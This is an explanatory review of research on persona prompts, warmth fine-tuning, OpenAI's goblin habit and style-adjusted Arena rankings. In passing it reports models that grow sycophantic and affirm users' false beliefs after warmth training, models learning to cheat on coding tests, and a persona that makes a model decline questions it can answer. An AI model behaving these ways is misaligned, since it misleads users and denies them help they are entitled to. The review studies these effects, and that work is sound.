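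On GPQA Diamond, no expert persona significantly improved any model's accuracy, even when the expertise matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert persona, and accuracy fell significantly in nine cases. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which improved with all five experts tested. The engineer persona, for example, raised its accuracy by 8.9 percentage points.

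Low-knowledge personas often lowered accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, all three lowered it for o4-mini, and the toddler persona lowered it for GPT-4o. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 9.8 points higher with the young child persona (p = 0.005). This gain may be due to chance, because the three low-knowledge personas and six models alone make 18 comparisons on this test, and correcting for those raises p to about 0.09.

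These results do not rule out small benefits. Basil and colleagues' confidence intervals for the two gains extend about 6 points either way, so a study of this size could easily miss a true gain of 2 or 3 points. Their baseline also had a system prompt that called the model "a very intelligent assistant", so the experiment measured what a specific field of expertise adds to a general claim of intelligence, rather than how a persona compares with none.

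A persona can also change whether a model answers. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was assigned the role of an expert in an unrelated field, it declined to answer in 42% of trials on average, usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise. It could attempt the same questions without that role, so the role caused the refusals.

### Names, colours and specialists

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on 27 tasks covering factual knowledge, mathematics and logic. Expert personas improved accuracy or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) improved on 37% of the tasks when it played a fairly specialised expert, such as an expert in ancient history rather than history in general.

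These specialised roles may have helped by giving the model a hint. Another language model read each question and wrote a role to suit it, such as an expert in "properties of the ceiling function", which reveals the concept the problem involves. Prompting with the topic alone would show how much of the gain depends on the persona.

Matching the expert to the question mattered little. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.2 points with each step from an unrelated expert to a related one, and then to the right one. It rose by 0.7 points with each step up in education, from "uneducated" to graduate level.

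More surprisingly, details with no bearing on the task could lower accuracy. Luz de Araujo and colleagues told the models that they had one of twelve names, such as Gustavo or Yumi, or one of six favourite colours. Accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points in the worst of 4,374 possible comparisons (nine models, 27 tasks and 18 details).

For each task, their measure of robustness uses the name or colour with the worst result, which exaggerates the typical effect. If names had no effect and each of the twelve had an independent 2.5% chance of a significant drop, the worst name would still show a significant drop in about 26% of the tasks. For six colours, the figure would be 14%, which matches the smallest share of tasks with a significant effect, found for colours in a small Qwen model. The largest share, 59%, is much too high to explain this way, and a regression across all the models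 and tasks also found that irrelevant details lowered accuracy on average.

The researchers extracted answers with fixed text patterns, so some of these marks may have been lost on correct answers with an unexpected layout.

Telling small models to ignore irrelevant attributes made them worse. In the two largest models, this instruction reduced the effect of names and colours, and so did having the model answer without a persona and then revise its answer in character.

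### Lower scores and more refusals

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reported that personas lower accuracy on factual questions but make models better at refusing harmful requests. Accuracy on MMLU was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a role of about five tokens ("You are a mathematician") and 66.3% with a description of about 150 tokens. Hu and colleagues suggest that the persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts.

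They scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters, so answers in an unexpected layout cannot explain the drop. But the results for individual models don't fit their explanation well. The table gives MMLU accuracy in per cent. R1-Llama and R1-Qwen are small models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model.

| Model | Default system prompt | Empty system prompt | Average of 12 personas | Matched persona |
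|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 71.7 | 71.3 | 66.9 | 69.0 |
| Mistral (7B) | 59.8 (has none) | – | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 68.4 | 64.0 | 49.1 | 46.3 |
| R1-Llama (8B) | 53.1 | 51.0 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| R1-Qwen (7B) | 52.6 | 51.5 | 35.1 | 34.4 |

A persona replaces the model's default system prompt, and removing that prompt alone lowered accuracy. R1-Llama lost 2.6 points of accuracy with the matched persona, 2.1 of which it also lost with an empty system prompt.

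For social sciences and a group of miscellaneous subjects, Hu and colleagues used a "highly capable and genuinely helpful assistant" as the matched persona rather than an expert. All of Qwen2.5's loss came from these two groups, and its scores with the science and humanities experts were the same as without a persona. The assistant persona lowered Llama 3.1's accuracy from 77.3% to 21.8% on social sciences, but only from 74.2% to 68.0% on the miscellaneous subjects. Interference with recall should push accuracy towards the 25% expected from guessing, not below it, so the 21.8% suggests a bias towards certain answer letters or a fault in the test.

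The increase in refusals is easier to explain, because the model was following an explicit instruction. The full description of the Safety Monitor persona tells it to keep firm boundaries against harmful content. With this persona, the share of requests refused on JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to get past safety training, rose from 53.2% to 70.9%, or 14 more refusals out of 79 prompts. The tests contained only harmful requests, so they cannot show whether the model also refused harmless ones. The two R1 models refused almost nothing with or without a persona. Hu and colleagues infer that a persona can only strengthen behaviour that a model still has after training.

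They also claim that expert personas improve the style and structure of answers. In their main comparison on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations scored by an LLM judge, ratings rose in five of eight categories. But each category has only ten questions, and Mistral's ratings fell in all eight.

Hu and colleagues built a system, PRISM, to keep the benefits of personas without the losses. The model answers questions it has written itself, with and without a persona, and judges which answers are better. The researchers then train a small add-on to reproduce the better persona answers, and a switch that activates it only for questions where it is likely to help. With PRISM, Qwen2.5's score on MMLU stayed at 71.7%, and its average refusal rate on three safety tests rose from 60.3% to 63.7%, compared with 67.3% for the persona prompts. Accuracy held mostly because the switch left the original model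 to answer about 94% of the MMLU questions.

### Open-ended answers

Multiple-choice tests cannot show how an expert persona affects explanations or advice. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini on 1,140 open-ended questions about medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not told which prompt had produced each answer, scored the answers from 1 to 5 on several qualities. In the table, "general expert" is a short instruction such as "You are an expert economist", and "selected specialist" is a more detailed role that a search system and another language model chose for each question.

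| Quality | No role | General expert | Selected specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Safety | 4.69 | 4.63 | 4.81 |

The roles made answers sound more expert and harder to read, with almost no change in accuracy. The gain in depth and the loss in clarity nearly cancel out in an overall average, but which matters more depends on the question. The selected specialist scored slightly higher overall than no role on requests for advice (4.40 against 4.38), but lower on requests to explain a concept (4.32 against 4.44).

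Xiao and colleagues wrote the specialist roles to encourage professional terminology, so the prompts themselves produced some of the trade-off. The specialist answers were also longer, and an LLM judge may score length and technical vocabulary as expertise. The questions were artificial, and only one model answered them.

### What a persona can and cannot add

Most of these results make sense if a persona changes how a model uses what it has learned, without adding to it. A persona can select a manner, such as a specialist's vocabulary, or priorities, such as the Safety Monitor's caution. It can also make a model act as though it knew less than it does, as with the toddler persona or the expert persona that declines a question from another field.

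An expert persona cannot supply a fact that the model never learned, and an assistant already tries to answer correctly without one. In the invented example of the textbook and the forum, an assistant that gave the textbook 95% of the weight was right 88.5% of the time. A persona that raised the textbook's weight to 100% would increase accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, while one that selected the forum would reduce it by 28.5. This asymmetry would explain why a toddler persona can lower accuracy more than a physicist persona raises it. Expert personas may help more when a model answers carelessly by default, or when the role hints at the method.

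This reading does not explain why a name or a favourite colour would lower accuracy, since neither implies ignorance. It also does not explain Llama 3.1's collapse with the helpful-assistant persona, or why Gemini 2.0 Flash gained from all five experts when many questions fell outside some of the experts' subjects. These models may be reacting to the presence or wording of the extra text instead of the character it describes. R1-Llama's average MT-Bench rating gives some support for this, since it rose about as much with the twelve personas on average (from 6.51 to 6.75) as with the matched ones (to 6.73). None of these studies compared a persona with a neutral passage of the same length in the same position, which would help separate the two effects.

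## Styles trained into a model

Developers can train a style into a model so that it appears in every conversation, whereas a persona in a prompt lasts only as long as the prompt. They may do this deliberately, to make an assistant friendlier, or by accident, when a reward favours some verbal habit. In April 2026, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute reported that models trained to sound warm made more factual errors. The same month, OpenAI traced its models' increasingly frequent references to goblins to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality.

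### Five models trained to sound warm

For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) selected 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations shared by users. They balanced the selection across types of request and had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 of ChatGPT's replies in a warmer style. The rewrites were meant to express empathy, use informal language and inclusive words such as "we", and validate the user's feelings, while keeping each reply's meaning and factual accuracy. The researchers compared 50 rewrites with the originals, a sample large enough to show common faults but one that could miss rare faults.

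They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on the rewritten conversations. Warmth rose sharply over the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they tested each model after its second pass.

Their main measure of warmth, SocioT Warmth, uses the older model GPT-2 to compare how probable a reply is after different openings:

W = log [P(reply | "My friend said") / P(reply | "The stranger said")]

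The measure also includes other warm speakers, such as a mentor, and other cold ones, such as an examiner. A higher W means the reply sounds more like something a friend would say. Human raters confirmed that the fine-tuned models sounded warmer than the originals. This check mattered because *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) later found that SocioT agreed with people about which of two replies was more empathetic only 31% of the time, worse than chance.

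### The rise in errors

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the models on 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded as questions about a relative). They added 125 prompts from a test of whether models promote conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The models answered in free text. GPT-4o marked the answers, and humans checked a sample.

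Error rates in models trained to be warm rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. A regression that controlled for model and task put the average rise at 7.43 points. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a web page about the study, gives the example of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models will reject it, but a warm model might say it is "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

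Accounts of the study give larger numbers. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 percentage points, but none of the four task averages reaches 10, so that range must describe particular models and conditions. In the press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote that warmth makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate", but a percentage decrease differs from a decrease in percentage points. If accuracy fell 30 points, from 80% to 50%, the model would be 37.5% less accurate.

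The average effect has the same problem on a smaller scale. In the regression, warmth multiplied the odds of an error by about 1.53. A model that was wrong on 20% of questions would become wrong on about 28%. That change is a rise of nearly 8 percentage points, but it could also be described as 38% more errors or 10% fewer right answers. Relative increases also look largest where errors were rare. For example, a rise of 5.4 points more than doubles an error rate of 4%. Across the four tasks, the relative rise in errors averaged 60.3%.

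### Sadness and false beliefs

The researchers then added to each question a sentence in which the user expressed an emotion, described their relationship with the model or said how much was at stake. In other versions, the user also stated a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

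| Added to the question | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| High or low stakes | 7.42 |
| Deference towards the model | 5.24 |
| Any of three emotions | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| False belief | 11.0 |
| False belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The other emotions were anger and happiness. If the three emotions have equal weight, the gap between warm and original models averages about 7.4 points for those two, the same as with no emotion, so sadness accounted for almost all of the effect. The gap grew by 19.4%, from 7.43 to 8.87 points, though Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as a 19.4% increase in errors.

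False beliefs made the original models less accurate too, but affected the warm models more. Ibrahim and colleagues summarise this as a 40% higher chance of affirming a false belief. When the user added neither a belief nor an emotion, the accuracy gap between the warm and original models was 6.8 points. Compared with the last two rows, this means that a false belief widened the gap by about 4 points, and adding an emotion widened it by about one more.

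The regressions use 439,792 answers to variants of only 1,625 questions. The average effect of warmth appeared across all models and tasks, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain it. Differences of about a point between conditions are less certain.

### What the controls rule out

The warm models scored about as well as the originals on MMLU and on the GSM8K mathematics problems, except that the smallest Llama model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often. Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to style, but these results make a general loss of ability or of safety training an unlikely explanation, at least for the larger models.

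The warm replies' shorter length explains little of the gap in errors. They averaged 734 characters, compared with 877, and longer replies tended to contain fewer errors. But each extra 100 characters was associated with an error rate only 0.32 points lower, so the difference in length accounts for about half a point. After adjusting for length, Ibrahim and colleagues still found a 6.99-point rise in errors.

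In the most informative control, the researchers trained Qwen2.5, the larger Llama and GPT-4o on the same conversations with cold replies (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below, and were always lower than the warm models'. So neither the conversations nor fine-tuning in general can explain the warm models' errors in these three cases.

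This control cannot show which part of the warm style caused the damage. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth. The cold style may also have been closer to how the models already wrote, so cold training changed them less. For GPT-4o, the cold training used a lower learning rate, so each example changed the model less.

Requests for warmth in a system prompt, without any training, had weaker and less consistent effects. Accuracy still fell by up to 14 points for Qwen2.5 and 12 for Llama when the user stated a false belief. (A user's own polite or rude tone had little consistent effect on accuracy in the experiments described earlier.)

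Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two causes. People often soften or avoid unwelcome truths to be kind, so warm language and accommodating content may appear together in the training text. Human raters may also have rewarded warmth over correctness during post-training. The first explanation fits the mixture account, because a warm style would give more weight to speakers who avoid contradicting others.

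### A critique with a different control

Shi and colleagues argue that the training data, not the warmth, made the models less reliable. They were responding to the study's preprint, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), in which the cold control covered only two models. To separate the effect of the data from that of the tone, they trained models on warm rewrites of ChatGPT's replies and, as a control, on the original replies. They used 15,870 ShareGPT conversations and three models with about 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1.

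The table shows averages across the three models. It also includes a second experiment, in which examples similar to the test questions replaced ShareGPT. The first four rows are percentages, and the last is a rating from 1 to 5.

| Test | Before training | ShareGPT, original replies | ShareGPT, warm | Similar tasks, warm | Similar tasks, varied tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 76 | 69 | 71 | 76 | 74 |
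| TriviaQA | 56 | 49 | 50 | 55 | 56 |
| MedQA | 64 | 59 | 59 | 64 | 61 |
| Honesty (MASK) | 50 | 46 | 55 | 35 | 52 |
| Empathy in counselling | 3.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

After training on the original replies, the models lost 5 to 7 points on the three factual tests. Rewriting the replies to be warmer greatly increased empathy but made no further difference to accuracy. Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to a mismatch between long chat conversations and short test questions.

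That seems to contradict the cold control, in which fine-tuning on ShareGPT conversations did little harm. Model size may partly explain this, since the only model that lost general ability in the Oxford study also had 8 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues also trained on about ten times as many conversations. The quality of the replies may matter too. GPT-4o wrote the cold replies, while the original replies came from whatever version of ChatGPT people were using at the time and may have been worse examples to learn from.

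The tests were also less suited to detecting the kind of error that Ibrahim and colleagues found. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, in which a model cannot soften a correction. Their sycophancy test could hardly show an increase, because the models already agreed with the user about 95% of the time before training. They also did not test the ShareGPT-trained models with sad or angry users. Their results show that small models can lose accuracy after this kind of training without becoming warmer, but they do not show that warmth was harmless in the larger models. Training the larger models on the original replies and marking their free-text answers would test this better.

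### Attempts to keep both warmth and accuracy

For the second experiment, Shi and colleagues took 4,803 examples from datasets related to the abilities they were testing. In one version, GPT-4o answered everything warmly. In the other, its tone was direct for mathematics, logic and law, firm with mistaken users, professional on medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support.

Warm training now lowered scores on each factual test by about a point at most. But it did not raise the average counselling score, so the models may have stayed accurate partly because they became only slightly warmer. On other empathy measures in the study, however, the warm models ranked highest in 17 of 18 comparisons. Practice on similar questions may also have hidden some loss of accuracy, and this experiment had no control without a change of tone.

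The results for warm training were worse on the honesty test, which measures whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as its belief. Scores fell by 9 to 23 points in all three models, while training with varied tones left the average about the same. With ShareGPT data, however, the warm models did better than those trained on the original replies, so the result depends on the data. In a preliminary experiment with one 7-billion-parameter model, Shi and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward empathy directly, which raised empathy but lowered honesty and factual recall.

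A prompt can also limit warmth to the conversations that need it. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the warmth instructions from the Oxford study, its TriviaQA score fell from 73% to 62%. Some of that loss may reflect rewording, because the scoring required an exact match. A prompt that asked for warmth only on emotional subjects avoided the loss. But prompts can overcorrect. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models on 390 conversations that invite sycophancy and 110 that call for some validation. A prompt for factual answers reduced sycophancy in every model but made seven of the eight significantly more likely to withhold warranted support.

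Changing a model's activations has not fully separated warmth from sycophancy either. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026), steering a model away from sycophancy also made it much less warm. Removing the part of the warmth direction that overlapped with sycophancy did not solve the problem.

### How the goblins spread

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a trained habit that nobody intended. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. An investigation found that the word "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52% more common, mostly in metaphors. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern in which users saw it.

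Many of the mentions were in conversations with users who had selected the Nerdy personality, whose system prompt asked for a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3%, so the ratio of mentions per response was

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. OpenAI does not give the actual rates, but if other responses averaged one mention per 10,000 responses, Nerdy responses would average one per 128.

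The prompt explains some of this difference, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk more about fantasy games. To find out whether training contributed, OpenAI compared answers its models had given to the same task during reinforcement learning, with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for answers containing either word. That is good evidence of a link, but those answers may also have been more playful in other ways. Adding or removing a goblin without changing the rest of the answer would show how much the word itself affected the score.

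Even a modest preference can build up over repeated rounds of training. If 1% of sampled answers mention a goblin and each round doubles the odds, about 24% would mention one after five rounds.

OpenAI gave this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins also became more common without it, rising by nearly the same relative proportion in both settings during training. This would be expected if training raised the model's raw score for such words by a similar amount everywhere. For example, a threefold increase could take the rate from 1% to 3% with the Nerdy prompt, and from 0.01% to 0.03% without it.

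The habit could also spread through training data, because developers often use a model's answers as examples for later fine-tuning. OpenAI found many references to goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also unusually common. Training on such examples makes the words more likely in new answers, which can then become examples themselves. OpenAI did not report how much this loop contributed compared with the direct effect of the reward.

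OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training. It never had a Nerdy mode, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress these mentions.

### When a habit stays with its prompt

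In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) independently tested when such a habit spreads. They fine-tuned small models on replies that all mentioned goblins, with the same system prompt before every example, then measured how often the models mentioned goblins with that prompt and with others.

How far the habit spread to other prompts depended on the training prompt. After training with "You are a helpful assistant", Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) mentioned goblins in 60.1% of its replies with that prompt and 50.5% with other prompts. For three other training prompts, the averages were 63.8% with the training prompt and 0.4% with other prompts. Across 120 fine-tuned models and four trained behaviours, habits tended to spread less when the training prompt produced activations further from the model's default. Zhao and colleagues conclude that training under a generic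 prompt changes a default persona that influences the model's behaviour under every prompt.

One of the system prompts was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. It mostly confined the habit to answers given under that prompt, where the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher than under the others. This is compatible with OpenAI's account, which uses a different scale. By OpenAI's figures, goblins also remained far rarer outside the Nerdy mode. Goblins are so uncommon in ordinary answers that even a rate of 0.4% could be a large relative increase, and people would notice it in a service with many users. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned their model on examples, whereas the habit in OpenAI's models began in reinforcement learning.

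They propose a way to confine a habit by adding a penalty to the training objective:

L = L_task + KL(original model ‖ trained model)

L_task is the ordinary training loss, and the KL term measures how far the model's probabilities under its default prompt alone have moved from their original values. With the penalty, Llama's rate of goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 50.5% to 6.1%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, to 64.0%. Mixing in the original model's own replies to the default prompt worked about as well. Zhao and colleagues also tested a version of the method on models that learned to cheat on coding tests, and cheating fell from 42–55% to at most 0.2%. They did not test the method on goblins in reinforcement learning.

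### How the two cases differ

In the Oxford study, the models' accuracy changed along with their tone, even though the training examples were meant to keep the facts the same. The references to goblins in OpenAI's models changed the style of the answers, and the company reports no effect on accuracy. But the habit spread beyond the condition in which developers had rewarded it. Ibrahim and colleagues could not observe that kind of spread because they trained their models to be warm in every conversation.

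A similar process could still produce both a verbal habit and a loss of accuracy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that optimising a model for a reward increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are over-represented among high-scoring answers. Goblins were over-represented among high-scoring Nerdy answers. If raters prefer warm answers, and warm answers more often agree with a mistaken user, rewarding warmth would also increase that agreement. Developers would find the agreement harder to notice than the mentions of goblins, because an agreeable wrong answer contains no unusual word to search for.

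The evidence also differs in quality. Ibrahim and colleagues compared models before and after a known change, used controls and published their evaluation data, so other researchers can dispute the cause. OpenAI investigated its own systems after the fact. It could see rewards and training data that outsiders can't, but its post gives mostly relative figures and no data to check them against. Zhao and colleagues' experiment makes it more plausible that such a habit could spread, but cannot confirm what happened inside OpenAI's training.

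## Adjusting human-preference rankings for style

People's choices between two answers reflect style as well as substance, and so does any ranking built from those choices. The best-known such ranking comes from Arena, a public website that launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. In August 2024, its operators introduced style control, a regression that estimates how the models would rank if their answers did not differ in length and formatting.

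### How blind votes become a ranking

In the procedure that *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes, a visitor types any question and two randomly chosen models answer it anonymously. The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the visitor votes for the better one. To keep the votes blind, the site discards conversations in which visitors try to find out which model they are talking to. Votes from these conversations make up less than 4% of all votes, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

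The site can't rank models simply by counting who beat whom, because most pairs rarely meet. In November 2026, the creative-writing page of Arena (2026) listed 425 models and about 1.5 million votes. Those models form 90,100 possible pairs, an average of about 17 votes each. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, gets around this by giving each model a single strength, β, and assuming that

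P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal strengths give 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. A logistic regression finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the fitted strengths put A above C even if A and C have never met.

Only differences in strength matter, so the site fixes one model's score and measures the others relative to it. On the Elo scale, a 400-point gap means the higher-scoring model has 10 to 1 odds of winning a vote. The top two models on the creative-writing page scored 1,525 and 1,521, so the leader would win only about 50.6% of votes against the runner-up. Models with overlapping confidence intervals can share a rank. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires at least 1,000 votes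 before a model appears in the ranking.

### Adding style to the regression

Style control adds one term to the formula for each feature of style. With a single feature, it becomes

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γz)

where z is the difference in style between the two answers and γ is the weight of that difference, which the regression estimates from the same votes as the strengths. For length, the difference is

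z = (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

LMSYS, the research group then running the site, introduced the method in *Does style matter?* (2024). The post explains that the formula divides the difference in length by the total length because a gap of 20 tokens is large between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (z = 0.33) but trivial between answers of 500 and 520 (z = 0.02).

Suppose two models are equally strong, but A writes 600 tokens and B writes 400. Then z is 200/1,000 = 0.2. With an invented weight of 1 on z, A wins σ(0.2), or about 55%, of the votes. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model has no term for length, so A's extra wins would raise its estimated strength 0.2 above B's, which is 35 points on the Elo scale. With the length term, the difference in length accounts for those wins, and the two estimated strengths are equal. Setting z to 0 then gives A an adjusted win rate of 50%.

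This only works if the relative lengths vary. If A always wrote 600 tokens and B always wrote 400, their votes alone could not show whether A won because it was stronger or because its answers were longer. The weight comes from comparing votes on the same models at different relative lengths. In the example, A would win 55% of votes when its answer was longer by this margin, 50% when the lengths were equal, and 45% when B's answer was longer by the same amount.

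### The published weights and the models that moved

LMSYS used four features of each answer: its length and its numbers of Markdown lists, headers and bold passages. It fitted the regression separately with all four features, with only the three formatting features, and with only length.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
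| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length had by far the largest weight. LMSYS normalised each feature before fitting, so these weights do not apply to raw differences such as the 0.2 in the example. If the normalisation divided each feature by its standard deviation, as is common, a model with an advantage of one standard deviation in length would win about 56% of votes against an equally strong model, compared with less than 51% for the same advantage in lists.

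The weight on lists fell by 72% when LMSYS added answer length to its regression on formatting features. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so part of the weight on lists in the formatting-only regression had reflected length.

The next table shows how the adjustments changed the rank of six models. The last column covers only "hard" prompts, a category of more demanding questions.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | All four | Hard prompts, before and after |
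|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 → 7 |

Before the adjustment, the four models in the table and a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash shared sixth place. Afterwards, they ranked between 4th and 18th. LMSYS had asked why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low compared with people's experience of them, and the results suggest that style was a large part of the reason. The top model stayed first after the adjustment, so its rank was not due to style alone.

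Although length had the largest weight, Claude 3 Opus rose much further when LMSYS controlled only for formatting than when it controlled only for length. How far a model moves in the ranking depends on both the weights and how much its style differs from its opponents'. The formatting-only weights also include some of the effect of length.

### Emojis and emotional tone

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji count and emotional tone to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the tone of each model's replies into five classes, from very negative (such as angry or sarcastic) to very positive (such as extremely enthusiastic). The table shows the weight of each tone when the regression also included length and formatting, and the share of votes that answers in that tone won against neutral ones.

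| Tone | Weight | Votes won against neutral answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 0.029 | 63.7 |
| Positive | 0.015 | 58.6 |
| Neutral | −0.026 | – |
| Negative | −0.043 | 36.1 |
| Very negative | −0.003 | 54.0 |

Emojis had almost no independent effect (−0.004). Length had a weight of 0.238, more than five times that of any tone. After the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

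The win rates are not adjusted for length or for which models wrote the answers, so they may exaggerate the effect of tone. Surprisingly, very negative answers beat both neutral and negative ones. If LMArena's sample answers are typical, voters may be reacting partly to mistakes rather than tone. The very negative sample bluntly but correctly rejects a nonsensical question about transporting Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge, while the negative sample criticises the wording of a puzzle and then wrongly concludes that a girl with one sister has seven. LMArena similarly warns that positive tone and quality may be correlated.

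The correlation could also be negative, since the Oxford study found that models trained to sound warm made more factual errors. A ranking that rewards a positive tone could then favour less accurate models.

### How the site applies the adjustments now

Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. Its dataset of past rankings has no style-controlled version for code, images or video. LMArena has also released Arena-Rank, the code behind the rankings, so outsiders can fit the ranking model to the site's public votes. The importance of style seems not to have changed much in the year after the method was introduced. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* (2025), which included votes up to July 2025, found that the style weights were fairly stable over time.

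The weights do not carry over to every use. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat, so it made the unadjusted ranking the default for search while it studied those effects.

The same method can correct for influences other than style. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of chats with a single model into comparisons between two random models. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one that had answered earlier in the conversation. When Arena began counting these votes in May 2026, it added a term for each bias to the regressions for text, vision, search and documents.

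### A second ranking with different controls

Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and evaluating models, built a similar ranking. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that occasionally asks users to compare their current model's next answer with another model's. The users don't know which model wrote which answer.

Scale's regression includes the differences between two answers in length, number of Markdown elements, and loading time. It measures length by the plain difference in tokens, so the gap between answers of 600 and 400 tokens counts the same as the gap between 2,600 and 2,400. On Arena's measure, the first gap is five times as large as the second.

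Users tended to prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers, as on Arena. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer won 67% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Scale ranked 13 models, and the table shows six of them under each control.

| Model | No control | Loading time | Length | Formatting | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
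| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most when Scale controlled for length. OpenAI's o3, which often answered without Markdown, rose four places when Scale controlled for formatting alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth after the adjustment, whereas adjusting Arena's rankings in 2024 did not change the leader.

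The effect of loading time is harder to explain. Users preferred answers that took longer to load, though they probably didn't like the delay itself. Scale suggests that users may associate a longer wait with more careful thought, but acknowledges that the regression may omit a variable that affects both the delay and the preference. For example, a slower answer might be better because the model spent the time reasoning.

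### When style is part of quality

The main objection to style control is that the votes are observational. Nobody varied the length of an answer while keeping everything else the same. Longer answers may win because length impresses people, or because longer answers tend to be more thorough.

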